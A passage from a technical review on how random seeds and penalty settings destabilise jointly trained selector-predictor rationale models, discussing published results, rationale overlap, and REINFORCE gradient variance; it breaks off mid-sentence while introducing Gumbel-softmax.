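# Seed Sensitivity and Training Instability in Jointly Trained Rationale Models

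## How a rationale model is trained and what the random seed changes

A rationale model is a text classifier that shows which words its prediction is based on. It consists of two neural networks. The selector reads the whole text and picks a small part of it, and the predictor receives only that part and outputs the label. The picked words are the rationale, and users read them as the explanation of the prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, where they call the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder. Others call the selector an extractor. The design is still in use. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, pair a selector and a predictor in much the same way, with pretrained text and image networks inside them.

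Training the two networks together is hard. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) found that the 2016 model needed a fairly extensive search over settings to perform well. Even after that search, performance varied a good deal between runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during a run. This is a more serious problem for a rationale model than for an ordinary classifier, because a rationale model's main appeal is its explanation. If changing the seed also changes which words the model selects, it is unclear what a reader can learn from the words selected by any one model.

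### From a beer review to a rating

Lei and colleagues illustrate the model with a review from the website BeerAdvocate. The reviewer gave a beer five stars for its look and four for its smell, and wrote about carbonation, a caramel aroma and "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The task is to predict the rating for look.

The selector first gives every word in the review a probability of being kept, such as 0.9 for "ruby" and 0.1 for "caramel". During training, the program uses these probabilities to draw a random mask, a string of zeros and ones with one digit per word. "Ruby" stays in about nine draws out of ten and "caramel" in about one. The predictor then gets only the kept words and outputs a rating. In Dai and Goebel's version, vectors of zeros replace the dropped words.

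In the simplest version, each word's draw is independent of the others. Lei and colleagues also built a recurrent selector, in which each probability depends on the earlier draws. It generally learned faster but ended up close to the simple one. The random draws can be dropped after training. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, take the most likely value for each word at test time, so their trained model always gives the same rationale for the same text, and the seed affects that rationale only through training.

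### The objective

Training adjusts the weights of both networks to minimise one quantity. Write $x$ for the text, $y$ for the true label, $z$ for the mask (with $z_t = 1$ if word $t$ stays), $f$ for the predictor and $\ell$ for the prediction loss. The objective is

$$\min \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z|x)} \Big[ \ell\big(f(x,z),\, y\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}| \Big]$$

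where the expectation runs over the masks that the selector might produce. Lei and colleagues predict star ratings and use the squared error for $\ell$. For classification, Jain and colleagues use the cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the true class falls.

The weight $\lambda_1$ is the penalty for each kept word. The weight $\lambda_2$ is the penalty for each switch between keeping and dropping words, so it favours unbroken phrases. On the beer data, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and $\lambda_2$ to twice that. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, the six words of the colour phrase form one block with two switches and have a penalty of 6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0030. Six words scattered singly over the review need twelve switches and have a penalty of 0.0090. That is about the mean squared error of a predictor that reads the full text (0.0087, with ratings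 scaled to run from 0 to 1). Because the penalties are similar in size to the prediction loss, a modest change in either weight can change which selection has the lowest total loss.

Some penalty is necessary because, as Bastings and colleagues point out, nothing else prevents the selector from keeping the entire text, which would leave an ordinary classifier with no meaningful rationale. Too large a penalty pushes the selector toward keeping nothing, since a mask of zeros incurs no penalty.

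One inconvenience of the original form is that $\lambda_1$ does not say how many words will come out. You have to try values and look. Later versions therefore start from a target length:

- Bastings and colleagues fix the share of text to select and let training adjust the penalty weight until the model meets it.
- Jain and colleagues charge only for length above a chosen share.
- Dai and Goebel penalise the squared gap between the number of kept words and the target number.

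A penalty weight of 0.01 thus means something quite different in one paper than in another. The weight still affects how much text a model keeps when there is a target for that amount. With a target of 10% on film reviews, Dai and Goebel's small text model kept an average of 13.2% of the text at the lowest weight they tried and 9.3% at a weight fifty times higher.

### Why training has to sample masks

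Computing the objective exactly would mean evaluating every possible mask and weighting each result by the mask's probability. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ masks, so a 17-word sentence has 131,072, and the average beer review in the data, at about 145 words, has roughly 4 × 10⁴³.

When words are drawn independently, the expected penalties are easy to compute. The expected number of kept words, for instance, is the sum of the keep probabilities. The expected prediction loss is harder to compute because the predictor reads the kept words together. "Good" means something different after "not", so the loss of a mask is not a sum of separate contributions from its words, and each mask needs its own pass through the predictor. Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, describes the same obstacle for a wider family of models that make a discrete choice partway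 through, such as choosing a parse tree. The number of options is usually exponential, which in effect rules out enumerating them. In practice, training draws a few masks per text and uses them to estimate in which direction to change the selector.

### What the selector learns from

The selector is trained without labels for which words are right. In Lei and colleagues' set-up, the star ratings are the only supervision, and human annotations of the reviews are used only for testing. Dai and Goebel call this supervision "remote". If a mask keeps "ruby red-amber color" and the predictor outputs five stars, the loss is low and training makes similar masks more likely. If the predictor has not yet learned what those words imply, the loss is high and training makes the same good mask less likely. The selector's feedback is therefore only as good as the current predictor, which has been trained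 only on words the selector chose.

Training from scratch can still work. Lei and colleagues report that on the smell ratings, precision (the share of selected words that fall in sentences about the right aspect) started low and became high after a few epochs of exploration. Their best models reached 96.3% precision for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. These figures come from models whose length weight the researchers had tuned, and are reported without a spread over seeds.

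### What the seed fixes

A program takes its random numbers from a sequence that the seed determines. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes the condition attached: the same seed reproduces the same result only if everything else in the environment is the same too. In a rationale model, the chance events are these:

- **Initial weights**, of both networks. Where the networks start from pretrained weights, as Dai and Goebel's do, chance sets only the new layers on top.
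- **Data order**, the sequence in which training runs through the texts.
- **Dropout**, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each step to curb overfitting.
- **Sampled masks**, drawn afresh at every step. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists sampling inside the model next to dropout as a source of variance. An ordinary text classifier has no counterpart to the masks.

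The experiments that vary these sources of randomness one at a time concern other kinds of network, so they can only suggest how much each contributes. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used separate seeds for data order and for the initial weights of the final layer, and trained every combination. The two seeds produced about the same spread in validation performance, each only slightly below the overall spread. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss for small language models was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two contributions were independent and additive, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. These standard deviations are rough estimates from five models per condition, but in both papers varying either source alone produced nearly as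 much spread as varying both.

A likely reason is that training amplifies small differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that pairs of short runs, identical except for a slight change to one initial weight, disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions. If so small a change is enough, its source hardly matters, and holding one source of randomness fixed will not remove most of the spread.

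The closest parallel to sampled masks comes from image generation. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studied a generator whose training loss uses fresh random noise at every step. Varying that noise alone reproduced 77% of the full spread between seeds, compared with 67% for the initial weights alone and 51% for the data order alone. Mask sampling may well be the largest source of variation in rationale models too, since it determines which words the predictor reads. But adding noise to an image differs from deleting words, so the comparison is weak evidence.

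What a different seed changes also depends on the code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, the seed controlled initial weights and dropout but not data shuffling, so the examples came in the same order for all three seeds in each group. The paper discloses this, but readers of other papers usually can't tell which sources of randomness the seed controlled.

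### Seeds and settings are different problems

Seed sensitivity is the spread in results between runs that differ only in the seed. Hyperparameter sensitivity is the change in results when a setting such as $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ or the target length is altered. A user can search for good settings, but has no reason to prefer one seed over another before training.

If a researcher tries twenty pairs of penalty weights and trains one model with each pair, some of the differences in the results come from the seeds, and the winning pair may have scored best by chance. Jain and colleagues treat the effects of the weights and the seed separately. For the 2016 model, they searched over twenty combinations of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, kept the one that scored best on development data, and also measured the spread over five seeds within a given setting. They had to repeat the search when they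 changed the desired rationale length. Dai and Goebel train each model with the same ten seeds, numbered 2026 to 2035, and report means and standard deviations.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping two common standards for explanations strictly separate. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge who reads a convincing explanation of a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend may mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

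Rationale models have a direct claim to faithfulness because the predictor never receives the words the selector drops. Jain and colleagues rely on this argument for their own variant, but add that it shows only which part of the text informed the prediction, not why the selector chose that part or what the predictor did with it. Jacovi and Goldberg want such claims tested like any others, even when the model's design makes them seem natural.

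They also point out that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical decisions. Two runs of a rationale model that agree on every label but select different words would therefore fail. Whether they should is debatable, because the two predictors used different words, so each rationale might be correct about its own model.

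Plausibility is easier to measure, usually with rationale F1, which combines precision (how many of the selected words human annotators had marked) with recall (how many of the marked words the model selected). Dai and Goebel object to using such agreement as an objective measure of quality. If biased data lead a model to predict cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report, the rationale should be the hospital's name, so that the reader knows not to trust the prediction. Dai and Goebel instead score models by accuracy at a fixed rationale length.

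### The data

A handful of datasets recur in this literature.

- **BeerAdvocate**: about 1.5 million beer reviews with star ratings for aspects such as look and smell, 994 of them with annotations of which aspect each sentence covers. Ratings for different aspects correlate strongly, so Lei and colleagues trained on subsets in which the link is weaker.
- **Movies**: 2,000 film reviews with positive or negative labels, several hundred words each, in which annotators marked the telling phrases.
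- **MultiRC**: passages with a question and a candidate answer, which the model must label true or false.
- **Evidence Inference**: reports of clinical trials; the model must decide whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference.
- **SST**: single sentences, 17 words on average, with positive or negative labels. Jain and colleagues had no human rationales for it.
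- **AGNews**: short news items in four topics, also without human rationales in their experiments.
- **HateXplain**: social media posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, and in which they marked the words behind their decision.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, including Movies, MultiRC and Evidence Inference. People do not fully agree on the rationales, which sets a practical ceiling on rationale F1. Individual annotators scored about 0.80 against the reference on Movies and 0.75 on MultiRC. The Movies annotations are also uneven, because the original annotators did not mark all the evidence and DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller markings for the last part of the data. As a result, Jain and colleagues count 9% of the words as marked in the training reviews and 31% in the test reviews.

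## What has been measured across seeds and settings

In 2020, Jain and colleagues rebuilt two rationale models on BERT, a pretrained language network, and retrained them with different seeds on five datasets. The models were Lei and colleagues', which makes an all-or-nothing random draw for each word, and Bastings and colleagues', which replaces that draw with a smoother random variable so that gradients can pass through the selection. Jain and colleagues scored every run by macro F1 on the labels, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. It is called label F1 below to distinguish it from rationale F1.

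The table lists the lowest and highest label F1 across seeds when each model had to use one unbroken span of a set length. FRESH, Jain and colleagues' own method, appears in two versions. The last column gives results for a classifier that reads the full text.

| Data (share of text used) | Lei et al. | Bastings et al. | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | 0.49–0.83 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.69–0.72 | 0.89–0.90 |
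| AGNews (20%) | 0.85–0.89 | 0.18–0.78 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.94–0.94 |
| Evidence Inference (10%) | 0.45–0.56 | 0.40–0.49 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Movies (30%) | 0.80–0.92 | – | 0.90–0.94 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.93–0.97 |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.62–0.64 | 0.30–0.50 | 0.60–0.62 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.68–0.69 |

On SST, the worst run of Lei and colleagues' model scored about chance for two balanced classes, and the best run was a decent classifier. The ranges don't show how many runs went wrong, but the averages give some indication. When the model could use scattered words instead of one span, its five SST runs averaged 0.74, with a low of 0.47 and a high of 0.84. The other three must then have averaged about 0.80, so a single bad run accounts for most of that range.

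More training data did not consistently go with steadier results. Lei and colleagues' model was fairly steady on AGNews and MultiRC, which have by far the most training texts of the five datasets. Bastings and colleagues' model had its widest ranges on those two, and its worst run on AGNews scored 0.18, below the 0.25 or so that random guessing among four topics would give.

### FRESH, and where it was no steadier

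FRESH avoids joint training. Jain and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier on full texts. They then score each word's importance using either the classifier's attention weights or its gradients (how strongly the output would react to a small change in the word's representation), and keep the highest-scoring span or words. They train a new predictor from scratch on only those excerpts. The importance scores don't have to describe the first classifier faithfully, because the rationale is meant to explain the second one. FRESH also has no penalty weights to search over.

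With gradient scores, FRESH had a narrower range than Lei and colleagues' jointly trained model on all five datasets. With attention scores, its range was also much narrower on SST and Movies, but it was wider on Evidence Inference, at 0.59–0.73 against 0.45–0.56 for the joint model. FRESH's worst run on that dataset still scored higher than the joint model's best. I would not read much into the wider range, because it shrank to 0.64–0.70 when attention-based FRESH could select scattered words on the same data, and with five runs one unlucky seed can determine the range.

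A more stable model is also not necessarily a better one. Gradient-based FRESH varied by only 0.03 on SST, but its average was slightly below that of the less stable model it was meant to improve on.

Jain and colleagues also trained Lei and colleagues' model with some human word labels. This raised label F1 considerably on Evidence Inference, though the runs still varied. It made no difference on MultiRC.

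### How fair the comparison was

The two jointly trained models were at some disadvantage. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned only the top two layers of BERT to save computation. They note that methods like Bastings and colleagues' tend to set the vectors of dropped words to zero, which may harm a BERT-type network when its lower layers cannot adapt. They also ran Bastings and colleagues' model with the settings from its original code, without searching for better ones, although they had changed the networks inside it. For Lei and colleagues' model, they used the best of twenty settings.

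Jain and colleagues fixed the rationale length for every model at test time because both jointly trained models tended to keep either everything or nothing, which would have made scores impossible to compare. But a predictor trained on whole or empty documents then received a 20% excerpt for the first time during the test, and that mismatch may have caused some of the low scores.

In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) reran Bastings and colleagues' model with five seeds, tuned it carefully and used its own selection rule at test time. Its label F1 on SST was 0.80–0.81, compared with the 0.58–0.62 that Jain and colleagues got. The two implementations may differ in other ways, but Guerreiro and Martins call the selection rule critical to good performance. Jain and colleagues' figures are therefore better evidence about how they ran the model than about the model itself.

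A few of the printed numbers also can't be right. Jain and colleagues report an average of 0.77 for Bastings and colleagues' model on AGNews. If one of five runs scored 0.18 and none scored above 0.78, the average could be at most 0.66, and reaching 0.77 would take at least thirty runs. Jain and colleagues state the number of seeds, five, only for FRESH and for Lei and colleagues' model. Their average for attention-based FRESH on MultiRC, 0.63, is higher than the maximum they report for it. The table is good evidence that some runs failed badly, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happened.

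### Runs that keep everything or nothing

Jain and colleagues searched over settings for Lei and colleagues' model, drawing the length weight between 0.01 and 1 and choosing the contiguity weight from 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. In many runs the selector never came near the desired length and collapsed, meaning that it kept either the entire document or no words. Since the settings differed from run to run, some of these collapses result from badly chosen penalties and would happen with any seed.

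DeYoung and colleagues also saw collapse when they tested Lei and colleagues' model on their benchmark. Without word-level labels, the model had a rationale F1 of exactly zero on five of seven datasets. They attribute two of the five zeros, on MultiRC and a set of commonsense questions called CoS-E, to degenerate training. A zero suggests that the model selected nothing, since selecting the full text would have included the marked words. The classification scores alone would not have revealed the collapse. On MultiRC, the collapsed model had a label F1 of 0.648, compared with 0.655 for the version that learned from human rationales. On CoS-E, the accuracies were 0.476 and 0.477. These are single results with no spread over seeds, so they show that collapse happens but not how often.

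Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, still describe the selector as often collapsing to all zeros or all ones. They trained the predictor on full texts before joint training, which appeared to reduce the problem.

Guerreiro and Martins provide the best measurements of collapse that depends on the seed alone. On the beer reviews, with a target of 10% of the words, their five runs of Bastings and colleagues' model kept between 0% and 17% of the text on average. Rationale F1 ranged from 0.00 to 0.90. The mean squared error of the predicted ratings stayed between 0.016 and 0.020, even in the run that selected nothing. The ratings in this data are apparently fairly easy to predict without the text, so prediction error is a very insensitive check for collapse.

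The amount of text selected also varied between runs of a model with no random masks. This model uses an attention layer that pushes neighbouring words towards equal weight, and it counts every word with a non-zero weight as selected. On SST, one run kept 14% of the text on average and another kept all of it, while label F1 stayed between 0.81 and 0.82.

Guerreiro and Martins' method sets a hard upper limit on the number of selected words. Its rationale F1 on the beer reviews was much steadier, at 0.56–0.68. On hotel reviews its F1 was also steadier, at 0.34–0.40, but it agreed less with people on average than Bastings and colleagues' model, whose F1 averaged 0.52 (range 0.37–0.57).

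### High accuracy with unstable rationales

Collapse is easy to spot by looking at the masks. It is harder to spot a model that keeps a sensible number of words and classifies well, but keeps different words from one seed to the next. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) provides the clearest data on this because it reports label F1 and rationale F1 for the same runs.

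Their first test uses random strings of 20 letters, each with one planted pattern that determines its class: "aba", "baa" or "abc". In "qabckhbaztrabmwcpope", the right rationale is the "abc" near the beginning. The later fragments "ba" and "ab" are decoys, which Ruggeri and Signorelli scattered through the data so that part of a pattern would not reveal the class. They generated 10,000 strings and trained on 6,400. Their second test uses HateXplain posts of at most 30 tokens, with the hateful and offensive posts merged into one class. A word counts as marked if most annotators marked it.

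They compared five models, each with five seeds. Four of them use joint training with gradients:

- FR, in which the selector and predictor share their recurrent layers
- MGR, in which several selectors feed one predictor during training
- MCD, in which an extra predictor reads the full text and guides the selection
- G-RAT, in which a separate attention-based model does the guiding

The fifth, GenSPP, is their own. The scores run from 0 to 100, with the spread over seeds after the ± sign.

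| Model | Strings: label F1 | Strings: rationale F1 | HateXplain: label F1 | HateXplain: rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR | 99.78 ± 0.20 | 54.07 ± 4.02 | 72.14 ± 1.12 | 31.15 ± 2.56 |
| MGR | 99.92 ± 0.04 | 50.34 ± 11.23 | 71.14 ± 1.16 | 29.38 ± 4.83 |
| MCD | 99.90 ± 0.04 | 65.70 ± 3.76 | 70.37 ± 1.06 | 27.92 ± 1.66 |
| G-RAT | 99.36 ± 0.82 | 50.22 ± 7.78 | 73.85 ± 1.05 | 36.17 ± 1.62 |
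| GenSPP | 99.00 ± 0.25 | 76.02 ± 0.64 | 69.71 ± 0.40 | 42.62 ± 0.73 |

On the planted strings, MGR had a label F1 of 99.92 ± 0.04 and a rationale F1 of 50.34 ± 11.23. All five runs classified the strings almost perfectly, but on average only about half of the letters they selected belonged to the planted pattern, and that share varied widely with the seed.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because a score of 99.92 has almost no room to vary. HateXplain is a fairer comparison because no model comes near the maximum score there. On that dataset, the spread of MGR's rationale F1 was still about four times that of its label F1 (4.83 versus 1.16).

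A predictor can be right nearly every time from half of the right letters. Ruggeri and Signorelli meant all three planted letters to be necessary, but their results suggest that they aren't. GenSPP kept an average of 2.29 letters per string and still reached 99.00, and when they lowered the target for the other models to two letters, all four stayed above 99. One likely reason is that the selector reads the entire string. If it keeps a "c" only when the class is "abc", that letter alone is enough for the predictor, whatever decoys the string contains.

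### The spread depends on how much text a model may keep

Ruggeri and Signorelli repeated the experiment on HateXplain with four target lengths. For FR and MCD, the effect of the seed depended strongly on the target length.

| Target share | Words kept (FR) | FR: label F1 | FR: rationale F1 | MCD: label F1 | MCD: rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.57 | 70.80 ± 1.15 | 22.52 ± 14.64 | 68.52 ± 2.79 | 21.17 ± 15.03 |
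| 16% | 2.49 | 71.90 ± 1.47 | 27.34 ± 13.41 | 70.03 ± 0.97 | 25.60 ± 6.98 |
| 22% | 3.46 | 72.14 ± 1.12 | 31.15 ± 2.56 | 70.37 ± 1.06 | 27.92 ± 1.66 |
| 28% | 4.35 | 73.09 ± 0.75 | 29.41 ± 1.32 | 70.26 ± 1.15 | 25.98 ± 0.76 |

FR looks stable at a target of 28%. At 10%, the spread in its rationale F1 is eleven times as large, while the spread in label F1 is still only about one point. Part of this increase is probably arithmetic. When a selector keeps only one or two words, the score depends heavily on whether they include the one offensive word, whereas four or five words will usually include it. The instability still matters because people want short rationales. G-RAT did better than the others at 10%, with a rationale F1 of 40.40 ± 3.25.

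This complicates any general claim that a model is stable. Testing FR with five seeds only at 28% would lead to the opposite conclusion from testing it with five seeds only at 10%.

### Evolutionary search in place of joint training

Ruggeri and Signorelli designed GenSPP to prevent a selector and a predictor from keeping each other stuck in a poor selection. It has the same two parts as the other models but never trains them together. The search starts with 50 randomly weighted selectors. The program freezes each selector and trains a new predictor for three epochs on what that selector keeps. It then gives the selector a fitness score meant to favour accurate classification first and short, unbroken rationales second.

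The program pairs selectors to produce the next generation, with fitter ones more likely to be chosen. Each pair swaps a block of weights, and the program adds a little random noise to the offspring. It keeps the fittest 25 of the old and new selectors and draws another 25 at random, weighted by fitness. Over 100 generations, a run trains about 5,000 short-lived predictors. Each selector gets a new predictor, so it can't benefit from one that has adapted to its mistakes.

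GenSPP had the highest rationale F1 on both datasets, with the lowest spread. On HateXplain, however, its label F1 was the lowest of the five models, about four points below G-RAT's. Part of GenSPP's advantage in rationale F1 may come from not having to meet a target length. The other models had to meet one and kept about 3.4 words per post, whereas GenSPP learned to keep nothing in posts without hate speech and averaged 0.75 words.

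#### Starting from a bad selector

Ruggeri and Signorelli also sabotaged the start of training. For ten epochs, they trained the selector to keep or drop the first token, using the class label as the target, so that its choice revealed the class regardless of what the token was. They then began ordinary joint training.

On HateXplain, FR's rationale F1 fell from 31.15 to 7.22, but its label F1 fell only from 72.14 to 71.00. MCD ended with a label F1 of 70.93, slightly higher than without the sabotage, and a rationale F1 of 13.88 ± 10.13. G-RAT's performance barely dropped. These results show more convincingly than the ordinary comparison over seeds that label scores can barely change while the rationale becomes worthless, because here the cause of the damage is known.

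A longer bad start also hurt classification in some models. After 20 epochs of sabotage on the planted strings, MGR's label F1 was 89.05 ± 11.15 and G-RAT's was 66.95 ± 40.28, a spread so large that some runs must have failed completely. MCD still scored 99.91. These experiments don't measure how often a random seed produces a start this bad. I suspect it is rare, since the sabotage took deliberate training.

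GenSPP recovered fully on HateXplain, with a rationale F1 of 42.81 ± 0.65 after 150 generations. But its test was easier, because only one of its 50 initial selectors was sabotaged and the search could discard it. In a harsher version, Ruggeri and Signorelli filled the whole population with noisy copies of the bad selector. Label F1 on HateXplain was then 66.41 after 100 generations, close to the 67.02 reached after 100 generations with one bad selector.

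#### Running times

One GenSPP run took about 36 minutes on the strings and 78 minutes on HateXplain, on a single consumer graphics card. The other models needed 7 to 9 minutes on the strings and 3 to 5 on HateXplain. Ruggeri and Signorelli argue that GenSPP's low spread should, in principle, make repeated runs unnecessary, which would offset some of the extra time. It would not offset enough on HateXplain, where all five FR runs together took under 14 minutes. GenSPP's program evaluates the selectors one after another, so running them in parallel would make it much faster.

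The networks in these experiments are also tiny, with at most about 17,000 trainable weights, and no text is longer than 30 tokens. It is unclear whether an evolutionary search would still be practical with a selector the size of BERT, or whether the spreads would be similar. Ruggeri and Signorelli avoided the beer and hotel reviews because they found overlap between the training and test texts, few annotated test reviews and only one annotator per review. Those objections also apply to Guerreiro and Martins' rationale scores, which come from the same two datasets.

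### Accuracy, agreement with annotators, and overlap

"Unstable across seeds" can refer to three quantities. Spread in accuracy is how much classification performance varies between runs. Spread in rationale F1 is how much runs vary in how closely their selected words match those that people marked. Overlap between two runs doesn't use human annotations, and is the number of words that both select divided by the number that at least one selects.

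People often use the spread in rationale F1 across runs as a stand-in for how much the runs' selections overlap, but it is a poor one. Suppose annotators marked 10 words in a text, and two runs each select 10 words and have a rationale F1 of 0.5. Each run has then selected five marked words and five unmarked ones. The runs may have selected the same 10 words, or they may share none, if each found a different half of the marked words and added different unmarked ones. The spread in rationale F1 is zero either way, while the overlap can be anything from 0 to 1.

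A large difference in rationale F1 is more informative because it limits how much two runs' selections can overlap. Suppose annotators marked ten words and each run selects ten. A run with an F1 of 0.9 selects nine marked words and one unmarked word, while a run with an F1 of 0.2 selects two marked words and eight unmarked ones. The runs can share at most two marked words and one unmarked word, which is 3 of the 17 different words they select between them, an overlap of 0.18.

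In general, if annotators marked $k$ words, both runs select $k$ words, and the runs find $a$ and $b$ of the marked ones, then they can share at most $k - |a-b|$ words, and

$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{k - |a-b|}{k + |a-b|} = \frac{1-\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between their rationale F1 scores. The bound works in one direction only. When $\Delta$ is large the overlap must be small, but when $\Delta$ is zero the bound is 1 and says nothing.

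This formula limits how much MGR's best and worst runs could have overlapped. If 11.23 is a standard deviation, the best and worst of the five scores must differ by at least 20 points. The model kept about three letters per string and the planted patterns have three, so the formula applies roughly to the test set as a whole and gives an overlap of at most about 0.66 for those two runs. At least a third of the letters that the pair selected therefore came from only one of them. That is a real difference for two classifiers that are both right more than 99% of the time, but it falls well short of proving that their selections had little in common. The true overlap could be far lower than 0.66, but it cannot be determined from the published scores.

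The beer results give a tighter bound on the overlap between rationales from different runs, but a less interesting one because one of the runs selected no text. That run had a rationale F1 of 0.00 and shares essentially nothing with the run that scored 0.90.

### No direct measurement of overlap

In a brief search, I found no study that measures how much the selected spans overlap between runs of a jointly trained text rationale model. The claim that runs with equal accuracy select wildly different spans therefore rests on indirect evidence, mainly the spread in rationale F1. I think the claim is probably true for some models and settings, such as FR on HateXplain at a 10% target. As far as I can tell, no one has measured how often it holds or how little the spans from such runs typically overlap.

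The closest measurements come from other kinds of model, and their results differ. The model in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022) explains each prediction with a logical rule made of small units called atoms. Across five seeds on Yelp reviews, explanations from different runs shared 90.04% of their atoms on average, and 71.27% were identical. The researchers attribute this to a training reward that has the same meaning in every run. In the ordinary classifiers of *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), 40 to 60% of the most important units differed between seeds. Neither kind of model has a selector that hides words from a predictor, so these figures don't carry over to jointly trained rationale models. The first result does suggest, however, that self-explaining models can be stable across seeds.

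Measuring overlap directly would take little extra work, since it needs no human annotations and testing already produces the masks. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes a suitable design for ordinary classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned 200 models that differed only in the seed, kept those whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and compared explanations only on texts to which all the remaining models gave the same label. For rationale models, the comparison would also need a baseline for chance. Two selectors that each keep a random 10% of a long text have an expected overlap of about 0.05, and at 30% the figure is about 0.18, so an overlap of 0.2 would be well above chance at 10% but close to chance at 30%.

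## The case that noisy gradients cause the instability

Sampling is a common explanation for the spread between runs. The selector learns from a gradient estimate based on a few random masks, and the random part of that estimate can be much larger than the useful part. Jain and colleagues say the 2016 model is hard to train because its training method, REINFORCE, has high variance and is very sensitive to hyperparameters. Guerreiro and Martins call such models brittle and blame variability due to sampling. If they are right, a less noisy gradient or a selector that needs no sampling should make runs agree, and researchers have tried both.

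### REINFORCE with one word

Write $L(z)$ for the total loss with mask $z$, and $\phi$ for the selector's weights. A word is either in or out, so nobody can differentiate through the mask itself, but the mask's probability does change smoothly with $\phi$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla_\phi \sum_z p_\phi(z)\,L(z) = \sum_z L(z)\,\nabla_\phi\, p_\phi(z) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\phi}\big[L(z)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(z)\big]$$

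The right-hand side is an average over masks, so REINFORCE draws one mask $z$ and computes $L(z)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(z)$, which gives an estimate that is correct on average.

For a text of one word, the selector outputs a logit $s$ and keeps the word with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The derivative of $\log p(z)$ with respect to $s$ is $1-p$ if the word is kept and $-p$ if it is dropped, so at $p = 0.5$ it is +0.5 or −0.5. If the loss is 0 when the selector keeps the word and 1 when it drops it, the gradient estimate, which is the loss times this derivative, is 0 half the time and −0.5 the other half. Its mean is the exact gradient, −0.25, and its standard deviation is 0.25, equal to the gradient's magnitude. Because the gradient is negative, training raises the logit and makes the selector more likely to keep the word.

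Adding 10 to both losses leaves the word exactly as useful as before, but the two estimates become 10 × 0.5 = 5 and 11 × (−0.5) = −5.5. The mean is still −0.25, while the standard deviation rises to 5.25. Half of the updates now push the logit the wrong way, and each of these is twenty times as large as the true gradient. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would require averaging over 441 masks.

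Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss removes the noise in this example. With a baseline of 10.5, the estimates are −0.5 × 0.5 and 0.5 × (−0.5), which both equal −0.25. The mean doesn't change because the derivative of $\log p(z)$ averages to zero.

### Why long texts are worse

In a real text, the other words have the same effect as the added 10. Every word's update uses the loss of the whole mask, so the update for "ruby" depends on which other words, such as "amber" and "caramel", that draw included.

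Suppose there are 20 other words, the selector keeps each with probability 0.5, and each dropped word adds 1 to the loss. Together they add 10 on average, but the total varies between draws. The standard deviation of the gradient estimate for the original word is 5.37 without a baseline and 1.12 with a baseline of 10.5. The baseline removes the other words' average effect but not the variation around it, so the standard deviation is still more than four times the true gradient. In this example, reducing it to the size of the true gradient takes as many masks as there are other words. For the average beer review, that would be 144 masks, but training usually draws only a few.

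The example exaggerates the problem somewhat. Words that the selector almost always keeps or drops add little noise, and each update averages over a batch of texts (256 reviews in Bastings and colleagues' beer experiments). But as Bastings and colleagues point out, Lei and colleagues computed the length and contiguity penalties on the sampled masks rather than in expectation, which added some unnecessary noise.

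Noise alone would only make training slower. For noise to leave runs with different rationales, an early accident has to be hard to undo, and the gradient formula suggests how this could happen. In the one-word example the true gradient is $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only −0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. Once a few unlucky updates have pushed a useful word down to 1%, the gradient that could bring it back is 25 times smaller, and 99 masks in 100 leave the word out. If the same happens to every word, the selector has collapsed. *Optimizing model-agnostic Random Subspace ensembles* (2021) uses the same kind of gradient to choose input features and also warns that the gradient's high variance can make training very unstable.

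### Gumbel-softmax: less noise, some bias

REINFORCE uses only the value of the loss, while the main alternative uses its slope, which is how the loss would change if a word were slightly more or less present. Adding 10 to every loss doesn't change the slope, so this alternative avoids the problem above.

A slope requires something between "in" and "out". Gumbel-softmax supplies it by adding random noise $\varepsilon$ to the logit and computing a soft value

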